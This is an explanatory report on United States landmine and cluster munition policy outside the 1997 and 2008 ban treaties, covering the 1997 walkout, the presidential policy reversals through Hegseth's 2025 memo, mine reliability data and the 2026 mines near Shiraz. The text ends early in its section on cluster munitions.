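# United States practice under the landmine and cluster munition bans it never joined

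## What do the two treaties ban, and why is the United States outside them?

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 outlaw two kinds of weapon known for killing civilians after wars end. Most of the world's governments belong to the first and more than half to the second, but the United States belongs to neither. It joined the last round of talks on the mine treaty and walked out, and it took no part in the cluster munition talks.

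For long stretches, though, American conduct came close to what the mine treaty requires. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) records one isolated use of antipersonnel mines, in Afghanistan in 2002, no new production, and no transfers until the United States supplied Ukraine in 2024. In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an end to the limits on where American forces may lay these mines.

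### The weapons

A mine is placed under, on or near the ground and explodes when someone or something touches it or comes close. The treaty text, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, from the United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS), defines an antipersonnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". An anti-vehicle mine, which American documents usually call an antitank mine, is set off by a vehicle. The treaty does not ban anti-vehicle mines, even those with an anti-handling device, a charge that explodes if somebody tampers with the mine.

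Antipersonnel mines harm civilians as well as soldiers because the victim sets them off, and an ordinary mine stays live for decades. In the mid-1990s the State Department estimated that mines killed or maimed more than 26,000 people a year, according to a policy brief by the American campaigner Holly Burkhalter for the Institute for Policy Studies.

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket, missile or bomb that opens and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosives, called submunitions. Armies value it for attacking airfields, columns of tanks and troops in the open. In *Breaking New Ground*, Docherty (2009) distinguishes two kinds of harm. During an attack, the submunitions cover a wide area, which in a town includes civilians. Afterwards, submunitions that failed to explode remain a danger. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people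 in 2025, and that civilians made up 87 percent of the victims whose status was recorded.

Docherty, who lobbied for the 2008 treaty, also points out a difference between the weapons that matters for the American position. A mine that kills a child ten years after a war has worked as designed, while a submunition that does so has malfunctioned. Lowering the dud rate (the share of submunitions that fail to explode when they should) would reduce these later deaths, which makes it tempting to treat cluster munitions as an engineering problem. But even a perfect fuse would not prevent the harm submunitions do when they explode as intended.

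### What members must do

The two treaties impose nearly identical core duties, though their other provisions differ in detail. Each member promises "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer the weapon it bans, or to assist, encourage or induce anyone else to do so. Neither treaty allows reservations.

| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
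|---|---|---|
| Destroy stockpiles | Within 4 years | Within 8 years, extendable |
| Clear contaminated land | Within 10 years, extendable | Within 10 years, extendable |
| Help victims | Members "in a position to do so" | Every member, for victims in areas it controls |
| May keep | The minimum needed for clearance training | The minimum needed for clearance training and countermeasures |
| Members | 161 | 112 |

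The ban on assistance affects alliances because a member's soldiers may serve beside Americans who are free to use mines. To address this, Canada declared when it ratified the mine treaty that merely taking part in a United Nations operation with a non-member that uses mines would not count as assistance.

The 2008 definition covers conventional munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing under 20 kilograms each. The text adopted in Dublin (Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008) excludes munitions that dispense flares, smoke or chaff, those built only for air defence, and those that produce electrical or electronic effects. It also excludes munitions that meet five conditions: they hold fewer than ten submunitions, and each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to find and engage a single target, and has both an electronic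 self-destruct mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. Docherty could name only three existing weapons that qualified for this exclusion, each with two submunitions: a German shell, a French-Swedish one and a discontinued American one. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon, an advanced American bomb, did not qualify. The 2008 treaty does not cover mines, so a canister that scatters mines from an aircraft comes under the mine rules.

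Both treaties have recently lost members. Five of the Mine Ban Treaty's 166 members decided to withdraw after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their exits in December 2025, and Finland and Poland were due to follow in early 2026, leaving 161 members unless another state has joined since. Ukraine is still a member. It announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, but the other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. The cluster convention has 112 full members, and another 12 states have signed but not ratified it. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first member to leave, and Vanuatu joined that September.

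### The mine rules that do bind the United States

The United States is still bound by some international rules on mines. In 1999 it ratified Amended Protocol II, a 1996 addition to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), an older treaty that regulates arms such as mines and incendiaries. *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention* (Groves and Bromund 2010), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, sets out the protocol's terms. Every antipersonnel mine must contain at least eight grams of iron so that a detector can find it. Forces must record where they lay mines, and must warn civilians before scattering them from a distance unless circumstances prevent it. Ninety percent of mines must destroy themselves within 30 days, with a backup that leaves no more than one in a thousand working after 120 days.

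The protocol exempts long-lived antipersonnel mines from its self-destruct rule if they are laid by hand inside a marked, fenced and guarded area. This exemption suits a fixed frontier such as Korea's. Groves and Bromund incorrectly present the rule as covering all antipersonnel mines.

A restriction of this kind regulates how mines are built, laid and recorded. An army can keep its stockpile, training and war plans, and a government can decide to use more mines without breaching it. Wider use of self-destructing mines under the Hegseth order, for example, is lawful under the protocol as long as the forces laying them follow its rules. A ban removes the stockpile, and with it the option to use more mines later. It is also easier for an outsider to check, since any use is a breach.

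### The walkout of September 1997

The Mine Ban Treaty grew out of disappointment with that protocol. By the time diplomats finished amending it in May 1996, more than 40 states wanted a complete ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return before the end of 1997 and sign one. Maslen and Herby (1998), who were both in the Red Cross delegation at the final talks, write in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that the invitation surprised the governments in the room. The negotiations that followed, known as the Ottawa Process, took place outside the usual disarmament bodies, where a single objector can block a text, and allowed a two-thirds majority to settle disputes.

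The United States preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus and includes Russia and China, but the conference could not agree to start negotiations. On August 18, 1997, two weeks before the last round of treaty talks opened in Oslo, the Clinton administration announced that it would take part after all, and it brought a list of changes it wanted.

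The United States sought a Korea exception that would have let it keep stockpiling and using antipersonnel mines on the peninsula. It worded the exception as a general rule for United Nations commands that had concluded an armistice. It also wanted the treaty to take effect later. According to Leklem's *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*, it proposed either delaying entry into force until most mine producers and users had ratified, or letting members defer parts of the treaty for nine years. During the talks the delegation dropped the geographic exception and relied on the nine-year deferral, which would still have protected the Korean stockpile for a time.

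Another American demand concerned "mixed" systems, canisters that scatter anti-vehicle mines together with antipersonnel mines meant to stop enemy soldiers from clearing a path. The draft treaty allowed an anti-handling device that was part of an anti-vehicle mine, linked or attached to it, or placed under it. The United States asked to add "or near", which would have exempted three American systems from the ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*.

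Finally, a member may withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months run out, it stays bound until the war ends. The United States wanted a right to leave if attacked. This was a large request, since a member under attack is the one most likely to want mines.

The other governments refused all of it. Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, gives the fullest account of why. African states, some of them among the most heavily mined in the world, made up about a third of the full participants. They jointly supported an immediate ban without exceptions, which was enough to deny the United States a two-thirds majority. Delegates also reasoned that concessions to Washington would gain one signature at most, because China and Russia would not sign any clear ban. An exception for one country's security would also encourage others to seek their own. Another state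 asked for a right to use mines in "exceptional circumstances", and Maslen and Herby report that the conference rejected it because any such exception would undermine the entire treaty.

The objection over mixed systems was partly about honesty. One negotiator told Velin that relabelling antipersonnel mines as anti-handling devices was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (1997) tends to support the negotiator's point. It describes the small mines in these canisters as anti-handling devices, but as evidence of their reliability it cites tests of 32,000 "APL", the standard abbreviation for antipersonnel landmines.

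The delegation withdrew rather than force a vote it expected to lose. On September 17, President Clinton publicly explained the decision in *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters* (Clinton, 1997). He named two unmet needs: a transition period and the anti-vehicle systems. He did not mention the withdrawal clause. He said that in Korea, 37,000 American troops and their allies faced a million North Koreans 27 miles from Seoul, across a mined strip where no civilians live. The conference adopted the treaty the next day.

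### Staying out of the cluster munition talks

Governments had discussed cluster munitions inside the CCW since 2001. In 2003 they agreed a protocol on clearing unexploded weapons of all kinds, but it did not limit the use of cluster munitions. In the summer of 2006, Israel fired about four million submunitions into southern Lebanon, most of them in the last 72 hours of the war. United Nations officials first estimated that a million were duds, and deminers later halved that estimate. When the CCW's members met that November, nearly thirty states sought a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions but failed to get one. Norway announced a separate negotiation, which became the Oslo Process. It copied the Ottawa model, in which a core group of willing states led the work, campaigners took part in the talks and no state had a veto. In Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted the treaty.

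The United States took no part in the Oslo Process, which produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions. *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions* (Groves and Bromund 2011) quotes Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, as saying in 2009 that American security interests "cannot be fully ensured" under the convention's terms. The United States instead sought a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that would restrict cluster munitions by type and leave the more reliable ones in service. Advocates argued that a CCW protocol, unlike the Oslo Process, could bring in Russia and other countries with large stockpiles.

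Campaigners and some governments that had signed the ban saw this as a threat. Docherty lists their complaints about the 2009 draft: it would offer states a softer alternative to the ban, dilute the legal precedent, and weaken the stigma on the weapon. The CCW works by consensus, so governments that objected could block the protocol. The United States valued that rule as protection against unwelcome treaties, but it wanted this one. In November 2011 the members failed to agree on the protocol, with supporters of the ban among the objectors, and the negotiations ended. The Convention on Cluster Munitions remains the only treaty devoted to the weapon.

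### The American case and the replies to it

The military argument for antipersonnel mines is that they help a small force hold off a large one better than anything else does. Groves and Bromund cite computer simulations at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in which an American platoon defended a wood against an enemy that outnumbered it about seven to one. The enemy overran the platoon every time when there were no antipersonnel mines and never when there were, and the mines raised the enemy's losses from 25 percent of its force to 94 percent. But the simulations compared using mines with using nothing in their place. Burkhalter replies that an army can change its tactics, buy more of other weapons, or remove the antipersonnel mines from its mixed systems. The treaty also allows charges that a soldier sets off by hand.

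Korea was always the hardest case for supporters of the mine ban. In a 2003 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, "Time to Sign the Mine Ban Treaty", Richard Matthew and Ted Gaulin argue that South Korea's better weapons, surveillance and terrain would defeat an invasion even without mines. They cite a Pentagon study which found that the mines already in the ground would delay an attack by only a few minutes. They also cite a 2001 letter in which retired officers, including former commanders in Korea, called the mines "not in any way critical or decisive".

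The second American objection is that the Mine Ban Treaty bans the wrong mines. The mines in the American mixed systems destroy themselves after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and if that fails, they stop working when the battery runs down. A National Research Council study for the Pentagon found that such mines create no significant humanitarian hazard. Yet treaty members may keep anti-vehicle mines that last for decades, with anti-handling devices attached. The objection has some merit. Campaigners answer that a device that goes off at an innocent touch counts as an antipersonnel mine and is therefore illegal, but as of 2000, by Burkhalter's own account, the members had not settled which devices those were. The campaigners' better argument is that poorer armies have little reason to listen if the richest army in the world condemns their cheap mines while exempting its own expensive ones.

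The officials argued that an army that gives up cluster munitions may instead fire more large single warheads at the same target, each with more explosive and more dangerous if it fails to detonate. Critics replied that cluster munitions were built for use against Cold War tank formations and had little place in modern, mostly urban fighting. Groves and Bromund called that a guess about future wars, and the war in Ukraine, where both sides have fired cluster munitions, supports their view more than the critics'.

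They also object to the form of the treaties, calling them exercises in moral pressure that nobody can verify or enforce. The mine treaty allows fact-finding missions on a member's territory, but its drafters knew it was looser than an arms control agreement. The Red Cross defended that choice during the negotiations, arguing that states had very largely respected earlier bans on particular weapons even though those bans had no inspectors. It also pointed out that the vast majority of states observed the 1899 prohibition of expanding "dum-dum" bullets, although two major powers had voted against it.

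Those who wanted a strict text without the United States similarly expected the bans to create a stigma, a shared judgment that a weapon is illegitimate, which would discourage governments from using or defending it even where no law forbids it. Human Rights Watch knows of no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any member of the cluster convention since 2008. But members had promised not to use them, and many had little wish to in the first place. The United States had made no such promise, held large stockpiles, and had given its reasons for keeping them. The members' record therefore doesn't show whether stigma can restrain a great power that has accepted no legal duty.

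## How did United States landmine policy and practice change from 1991 to 2026?

American policy on antipersonnel mines has changed direction five times since 1998, when President Clinton set a target date for joining the Mine Ban Treaty. George W. Bush dropped that target in 2004. Barack Obama moved back toward the treaty in 2014, Donald Trump moved away from it in 2020, Joe Biden moved toward it again in 2022, and Trump moved away again in 2025. Before the 2025 change, the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, had already counted seven landmine policies since 1996.

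Practice changed much less than policy. American forces have used antipersonnel mines in only one known case since the 1991 Gulf War. The policies had more effect on which mines the Pentagon kept, what it planned for and, in 2024, what it gave away.

### The mines of 1991

During the Gulf War, American commanders could lay any mine in the stockpile whenever they judged it would bring a tactical advantage. The fullest public account is *Military Operations* (2002), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. American forces took 2.2 million mines to the region, out of a worldwide stockpile of about 19 million, and reported using 117,634. All the mines they reported using had self-destruct mechanisms, and aircraft dropped nearly all of them.

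GAO's table divides that total into 27,967 antipersonnel mines and 89,667 antitank mines, so fewer than one in four were antipersonnel. Small Arms Review gives the same split. Some later accounts wrongly give the whole total as antipersonnel mines. They include Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* (2020), a country profile from the research arm of the international campaigns against both weapons, and *Understanding Landmines*, a guide from the Friends Committee on National Legislation (FCNL), a Quaker lobbying group.

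The mistake probably arose because most of the mines came from the Gator, an air-dropped canister that scatters antitank and antipersonnel mines together. GAO's figures work out to 72 antitank and 22 antipersonnel mines in each Air Force canister, and 45 and 15 in each Navy or Marine Corps canister.

Aircraft dropped Gator mines on an Iraqi-held airbase in Kuwait, along the flanks of American forces, and around places where Iraq might hide Scud missile launchers. The Pentagon could not give GAO any evidence that the mines had killed an enemy soldier, destroyed a vehicle or restricted the enemy's movement. The records were poor, however, so the mines may still have had some effect. According to an Army review, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and American ground units later found themselves moving through minefields they had not known about.

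### From the export moratorium to Clinton's target date

Congress imposed the first limit, a moratorium on exports of antipersonnel mines. It has been in force since October 23, 1992, and Congress has extended it several times. Between 1969 and 1992, the United States had exported more than 5.6 million of these mines to 38 countries, according to the Monitor. The moratorium did not affect what American forces could use, make or store.

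In September 1994 Clinton called at the United Nations for the "eventual elimination" of antipersonnel mines, the first such call by any government. The speech did not change the rules for American forces. The first limits on use came in May 1996, when Clinton restricted long-lived antipersonnel mines to Korea and training. American forces could still use self-destructing mines anywhere until an international ban took effect.

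After the United States walked out of the treaty talks, Clinton issued a second policy in 1998. It called for an end to antipersonnel mines outside Korea by 2003, including self-destructing ones, but excepted those in mixed systems. The United States would join the treaty in 2006 if the Pentagon, which wanted to keep the mines, had by then found and fielded suitable replacements for the mines in Korea and the mixed systems.

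Clinton issued his landmine policies as presidential directives. In 1991, commanders had decided for themselves whether to use mines, but under Clinton they could use them only where the president's policy allowed.

### Bush's line between persistent and non-persistent mines

In February 2004 the Bush administration abandoned the goal of joining the landmine ban and based its new policy on whether a mine was persistent, meaning that it stayed live until it was set off or removed. American forces would not use persistent mines of any kind anywhere after 2010. Until then, they could use persistent antipersonnel mines only in Korea, and they needed the president's approval to use persistent anti-vehicle mines outside Korea. They could still use non-persistent mines of both kinds worldwide, with no end date.

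This policy was stricter than the Mine Ban Treaty on long-lived anti-vehicle mines, which treaty members may keep. It was much looser on antipersonnel mines and abandoned Clinton's aim of eventually doing without them. It followed the American argument that a mine's lifespan matters more to civilians than its target.

### Obama's limits and the ageing stockpile

On June 27, 2014, at a treaty conference in Mozambique, an American ambassador announced that the United States, under President Obama, would no longer produce or acquire antipersonnel mines. The Pentagon would also study alternatives to the mines and the consequences of giving them up. According to Just Security's *U.S. Edges Landmine Treaty Path*, the administration said it was "diligently" pursuing solutions that would "ultimately" allow the United States to join the treaty.

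On September 23, the United States barred its forces from using antipersonnel mines outside the Korean peninsula. It also said it would not help other countries use, stockpile, make or transfer them except to defend Korea, and promised to destroy any stocks not needed for that purpose.

A less noticed provision of Obama's policy would have emptied the stockpile over time. Self-destructing mines depend on batteries with a shelf life of 36 years, and the policy ruled out replacing them or otherwise extending their life. The United States last made antipersonnel mines in 1997, so the newest batteries would expire in 2033. A Pentagon spokesman said in 2014 that the mines would begin to lose their usefulness in about ten years and become "completely unusable" ten years after that.

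### Trump's first reversal and Biden's return to the Korea exception

The Pentagon finished the study of alternatives in 2018, and the Trump administration used it as the basis for dropping Obama's limits. In the Department of Defense's *Landmine Policy*, which announced the new policy, officials said the study had found that the limits left a "critical capability gap". The Monitor dates the policy to January 21, 2020, but The Washington Times (2020) reported its release on January 31.

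Trump's policy allowed the use of non-persistent mines anywhere in the world and the production of new ones. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who each run American operations in a region or field, could authorise their use in major combat. The policy also moved responsibility for landmines from the president to the secretary of defense, who was already responsible for policy on other conventional weapons. It no longer distinguished antipersonnel from anti-vehicle mines, because officials considered the safety features of both sufficient.

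Biden kept this policy for 17 months. In April 2021, as Janes reported, the Pentagon confirmed that it remained unchanged while officials reviewed the reasons for it. In June 2022, Biden replaced it with National Security Memorandum 17, which largely restored Obama's rules. The memorandum barred the use, production, acquisition and transfer of antipersonnel mines outside the Korea exception, but allowed transfers for clearance work or destruction. As in 2014, no commander could authorise use elsewhere.

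| Policy | Antipersonnel mines outside Korea | Antipersonnel mines in Korea | New production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 1996 | Self-destructing only | All types | Allowed |
| Clinton, 1998 | Self-destructing only; from 2003, only in mixed systems | All types, with replacements sought by 2006 | Allowed |
| Bush, 2004 | Non-persistent only | All types until the end of 2010, then non-persistent only | Allowed for non-persistent mines |
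| Obama, 2014 | None | Allowed | None |
| Trump, 2020 | Non-persistent only | Non-persistent only | Allowed for non-persistent mines |
| Biden, 2022 | None | Allowed | None |
| Hegseth, 2025 | Non-persistent only | Non-persistent only | Allowed for non-persistent mines |

### Use, production and stockpile after 1991

The only operational U.S. use of landmines since 1991 that officials could confirm was in Afghanistan in 2002, though there may have been others. Special operations troops laid a mine while waiting for a helicopter to collect them, according to Pentagon records cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026), a Washington Post story. The State Department disclosed the incident in 2014 and described it as "a single munition".

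American troops also reportedly used Claymores in Afghanistan in 2009 and 2010. A Claymore fires fragments in one direction, and the treaty permits it if a soldier sets it off by hand but not if a tripwire does. The United States no longer maintains any minefields. It cleared the mines around its base at Guantanamo Bay in 1999, and the ones in and near Korea's demilitarized zone belong to South Korea.

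This restraint was not due to a shortage of mines. Small Arms Review reported, not long after GAO's 2002 study, that the United States had at least 90,000 antipersonnel mines in the Persian Gulf region. American forces invaded Iraq in 2003 and fought there for years, but they are not known to have used any.

The United States has produced no antipersonnel mines since 1997, as far as the public record shows, although no president prohibited production until 2014. In 1997, the year of the treaty talks, it made 450,000 for artillery shells and 13,200 for Gators, at a cost of $120 million. When Trump lifted the prohibition in 2020, defense officials said they had enough mines and did not need to restart production immediately.

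The stockpile of antipersonnel mines appeared to fall from about 10.4 million in 2002 to just over 3 million in 2014, but at first much of that reduction came from reclassifying mines. GAO's 2002 total covered the whole inventory, including more than 400,000 Claymores, while the 2014 total covered only the "active" stockpile. A 2010 Pentagon document listed another 7.2 million antipersonnel mines as unserviceable, left over from a reserve for Korea, or apparently awaiting destruction. Adding those to the active 3 million gives a total close to the one for 2002.

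The United States did go on to destroy some of its mines. The Army opened a plant in Oklahoma to dismantle its artillery-fired mines in 2004 and meant to finish by 2018, though it is unclear whether it did. In 2014 a contractor in Texas won the job of destroying mines from Gators and from the Volcano, a dispenser that the Army mounts on trucks and helicopters. The Monitor could not establish how many mines the United States had destroyed by the time Trump changed the policy in 2020. FCNL still puts the stockpile at about 3 million mines.

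### How safe are non-persistent mines?

The case for the 2004, 2020 and 2025 policies depends on the technical claim that a non-persistent mine stops being dangerous soon after it has served its military purpose. Its self-destruct timer runs for at most 15 days. If self-destruction fails, the mine should still become inactive when its battery runs out, within 120 days.

In 2020 the Department of Defense put the chance of a mine still being active "after a pre-determined period" at 6 in 1 million. At that rate, a field of 100,000 mines would have 0.6 active mines left on average, and most such fields would have none or one.

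Evidence from Kuwait suggests that American scatterable mines failed to self-destruct far more often than the Pentagon stated. After the Gulf War, the Kuwaiti government hired contractors to clear the battlefield in seven sectors. Conventional Munitions Systems, an American company, cleared one of them and reported finding 1,977 American scatterable mines that had neither exploded nor destroyed themselves. GAO pointed out that the Pentagon's stated failure rate for the self-destruct mechanism, 1 in 10,000, implies about 12 failures among all the mines used in Iraq and Kuwait during the war.

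The Department of Defense protested that GAO's draft relied on assertion and speculation, and it questioned the company's counts. It had some grounds to question them, since the company reported 746 antitank mines of a type fired by artillery, although the Marines said they had fired only 432. But the gap between the company's counts and the official failure rate remains even without the artillery mines. The company also found 1,046 Gator mines, which is 0.9 percent of the 116,770 that aircraft reportedly dropped, or about 90 times the official failure rate.

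Unrecorded Gator missions cannot explain a gap of that size. Aircraft would have had to drop more than 10 million Gator mines to produce 1,046 failures at a rate of 1 in 10,000, but American forces took only 2.2 million mines of all types to the region. The Pentagon supplied no alternative count. The head of its mine programme had visited the clearance work in 1992 and judged the company's records of its finds to be thorough and accurate.

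Army documents also cast doubt on the official rate. According to a 1998 field manual, two to five percent of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended. In a test of the Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way, though only one was a dud that could still explode.

| Figure | What it measures | Number in a field of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, 2020: 6 in 1 million | Mines still active after a set period | 0.6 |
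| Pentagon, as of 2002: 1 in 10,000 | Mines that fail to self-destruct | 10 |
| Amended Protocol II limit: 1 in 1,000 | Mines still working after 120 days | 100 |
| Volcano test: 1 in 564 | Duds that could still explode | About 180, from a single case |
| Kuwait, Gator mines only: 0.9 percent | Unexploded mines found in one sector | About 900 |
| Army manual, 1998: 2 to 5 percent | Mines that fail to self-destruct as intended | 2,000 to 5,000 |

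The Pentagon's figure of 6 in 1 million and the Kuwaiti finds could both be accurate, because they measure different things. A mine that failed to self-destruct but has a dead battery counts as inactive in the Pentagon's figure and as a dud in the Kuwaiti count. It will not go off as designed, but it still contains explosive, so clearance teams have to treat it as dangerous. During Gator tests, one antitank mine did not explode when triggered but activated when somebody picked it up and shook it. Former employees of the clearance company told GAO that mines they took to be Gators had exploded with no apparent cause more than a year after the war, and that they suspected the desert heat.

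By 2002 the Pentagon had tested almost 67,000 self-destructing mines at a proving ground, and none was still live afterwards. This result is consistent with the official failure rate of 6 in 1 million but does not establish it, because zero failures in 67,000 trials shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the true rate is below about 45 in 1 million. Conditions in war are also rougher than at a proving ground. Army manuals warn that self-destructing mines become less reliable on sand, snow, hillsides and hard surfaces.

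FCNL overstates the problem when it says GAO found that these mines failed at 150 times the Pentagon's rate. GAO found a large inconsistency that neither it nor the Pentagon could explain, and it did not measure how many of the duds were live. Its evidence does refute the Pentagon's stronger claim that self-destructing mines leave no hazardous mines on the battlefield. Non-persistent mines are still much safer in the long run than mines that stay live for decades.

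Neither rate covers the hours or days before the timer runs out, when an antipersonnel mine of this type is as dangerous to a passing child as any other. The self-destruct explosions are also a hazard. FCNL quotes a Ukrainian whose farm was hit by Russian scatterable mines, which went off about every 50 minutes throughout the day, with the last exploding around three o'clock the next night.

### The transfer to Ukraine

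On November 20, 2024, the State Department announced that it was sending Ukraine non-persistent antipersonnel mines, and the administration announced a second transfer on December 2. These are the only known American transfers of antipersonnel mines since the moratorium began in 1992. The administration did not disclose the types or quantities in either announcement, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Antipersonnel Landmine Transfers* (2024).

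Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, said that Russia had changed its tactics, with soldiers on foot now leading attacks to prepare the way for armored vehicles, and that Ukraine needed something to slow them down. He added that Ukraine was already making its own antipersonnel mines, and that American ones would be safer because they do not stay live. Officials also said that Ukraine had agreed not to lay them in areas where its civilians lived.

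Human Rights Watch objected that the transfers violated Biden's policy and broke with years of gradual movement toward the Mine Ban Treaty. The first point is hard to dispute, since the 2022 policy made no exception for an ally under attack. FCNL adds that the transfers broke the export moratorium. They also helped Ukraine break the promise it had made as a member of the treaty never to acquire these weapons.

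Austin's comparison with Ukrainian-made mines is reasonable if the American mines replaced them, but if Ukraine laid both, the transfer added to the number of mines in the ground. Outsiders cannot tell which happened. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports increasing indications that Ukraine used antipersonnel mines in 2024 and 2025, on a scale that remains unclear.

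### Hegseth's memo of December 2, 2025

Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and told the Pentagon to write a new landmine policy. Hegseth passed on the order in a December 2, 2025, memo from the Department of War (2025), the administration's new name for the Defense Department. The Washington Post made the memo public on December 19 in a story that also ran in the Daily Herald as *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. Hegseth argued that mines delay an enemy and steer it to where American firepower can concentrate, so a smaller force can hold off a larger one with fewer munitions.

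The first of the memo's two parts orders a review and lists what Hegseth expects in the final policy: no geographic limits on planning for or using mines, authority for combatant commanders to use them, continued development of new systems, a way for commanders to report gaps in their capabilities, and no destruction of mines that still work and are safe. The second part sets interim rules that took effect at once and apply until Hegseth signs the final policy.

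Under the interim rules, American forces may use only non-persistent mines, which must self-destruct within 30 days of being laid and have a backup that deactivates them. The rules cover both antipersonnel and anti-vehicle mines, whether laid by hand or scattered by aircraft or artillery. They are stricter than Amended Protocol II, which exempts guarded minefields. The Pentagon may keep a small number of persistent mines for clearance training.

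The memo lets combatant commanders approve the use of mines "when necessary for mission success in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", but does not define exceptional circumstances. A commander must notify the secretary "as soon as practicable" after authorising the mines, so neither Hegseth nor the president needs to agree beforehand. The memo sets no express limit on where mines may be used. Any restrictions will come from the rules of engagement for a particular operation.

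The rules on protecting civilians mostly repeat the protocol's, including its duties to warn civilians and record minefields. Forces must also deal with the mines without delay once active hostilities end. The department will transfer mines only as American law provides. It may acquire systems that an operator can switch on when a threat appears and off when it passes.

Amnesty International USA's *Reversal of U.S. Landmine Ban Endangers Civilians and Undermines Human Rights Globally* (2025) called the December 2025 reversal a major setback for civilians in conflict zones. FCNL accurately describes it as a return to the 2020 policy. Biden's limits had lasted from June 2022 to December 2025, so the Pentagon had operated under three sets of rules in nearly six years.

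The recommendation for a new policy was due within 90 days, by March 2, 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued that policy. No announcement or report of one has surfaced, and FCNL's guide, updated after March, still presents the December memo as current. This is weak evidence that no policy was issued, since the memo was not public for more than two weeks and came out only through the press. If there is no final policy, the interim rules still apply.

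The memo permits new production, and FCNL concludes that the United States is again among the world's producers, but the twelve countries it then names do not include the United States. Permission to produce mines also does not mean the Pentagon has ordered any. The Pentagon does have a reason to order more, because the batteries in a mine in its stockpile made in 1990 reached the end of their rated life in 2026. If production does not resume and nobody renews the batteries, the right to use these mines will have little practical value by the mid-2030s.

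Other governments are moving in the same direction. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said they plan to make antipersonnel mines, and Poland has talked of needing a million. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), published in November, counts at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest annual total since 2020. It names new use, production and acquisition of antipersonnel mines as contributing causes.

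### The mines near Shiraz

On March 26, 2026, about a month into the American and Israeli war against Iran, photographs appeared online showing mines scattered around a village outside Shiraz, in southern Iran. Bellingcat, an open-source investigations group, reported them first. Four munitions experts then examined the images for The Washington Post and identified the mines as BLU-91/Bs, the antitank mines used in the Gator system. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Gator.

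According to CBS News, an Iranian state news agency reported at least one death, while state television reported several. CBS could not independently verify the images. The War Zone's *Is the U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines to Stop Iranian Missile Launchers* reports that Tasnim, another Iranian agency, said the mines were mainly in the village of Kafari and looked like food cans, somewhat larger than a tuna can. Dimitri Lascaris, a Canadian journalist visiting with government escorts, saw four mines in the village. Witnesses showed him a bloodstain where they said a 31-year-old father had died.

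US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, declined to comment. A week later it released photographs of F-16s on missions there, each carrying four cluster bombs. The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026) linked these bombs to the mines. Open Source Munitions Portal (2026), a database run by weapons specialists, said only that the image "may be associated" with the mines, because several cluster munitions share the series of casings it shows. The identification of the mines on the ground is much firmer evidence than the photograph.

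The mines were apparently aimed at mobile missile launchers, as in 1991. Iran has missile sites in the mountains beside the village, one of them about three miles from the mines, and mobile launchers operate close to such sites. In the Gulf War, American aircraft scattered Gator mines around suspected Scud sites, but no launcher was reported lost.

The photographs show no sign of antipersonnel mines, either because the Air Force used a version of the Gator without them or because nobody photographed any. A standard Air Force Gator carries 22 antipersonnel mines for every 72 antitank mines. Even if the canisters near Shiraz carried that mix, four mines picked at random would all be antitank about one time in three.

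Whether the load was mixed matters for judging the December memo. Biden's policy, like the Mine Ban Treaty, restricted only antipersonnel mines, so both would have permitted a load of BLU-91/B antitank mines alone. A load that also contained antipersonnel mines would have violated Biden's policy and been allowed only under the new rules.

The interim rules also required a warning to civilians if circumstances permitted. In *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran*, Yager (2026) asked on behalf of Human Rights Watch whether American forces had warned civilians before or after the drop, and whether anyone was investigating the reported deaths. She asked for an answer by April 17.

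## How did United States cluster munition policy and practice change from 2001 to 2026?

United States policy on cluster munitions has reversed only once, while its landmine policy changed direction five times. In 2008 the Pentagon committed to stop using its less reliable cluster munitions after 2018, but in 2017 it abandoned that deadline. Barack Obama kept the 2008 policy and Joe Biden kept the 2017 one, so the rules did not change each time the presidency changed party, as they did for landmines.

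American forces used cluster munitions on a large scale as late as 2003, more than a decade after they had almost entirely stopped laying mines. They then ceased using cluster munitions, apart from one known strike in 2009, although no rule in force required them to stop. Since 2023 the United States has sent old cluster munitions to Ukraine and ordered new ones from Israel.

### Afghanistan, Iraq and Yemen

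From October 2001 to March 2002, American aircraft dropped 1,228 cluster bombs on Afghanistan, according to Human Rights Watch's 2002 report *Fatally Flawed*. The bombs held 248,056 submunitions, or 202 each.

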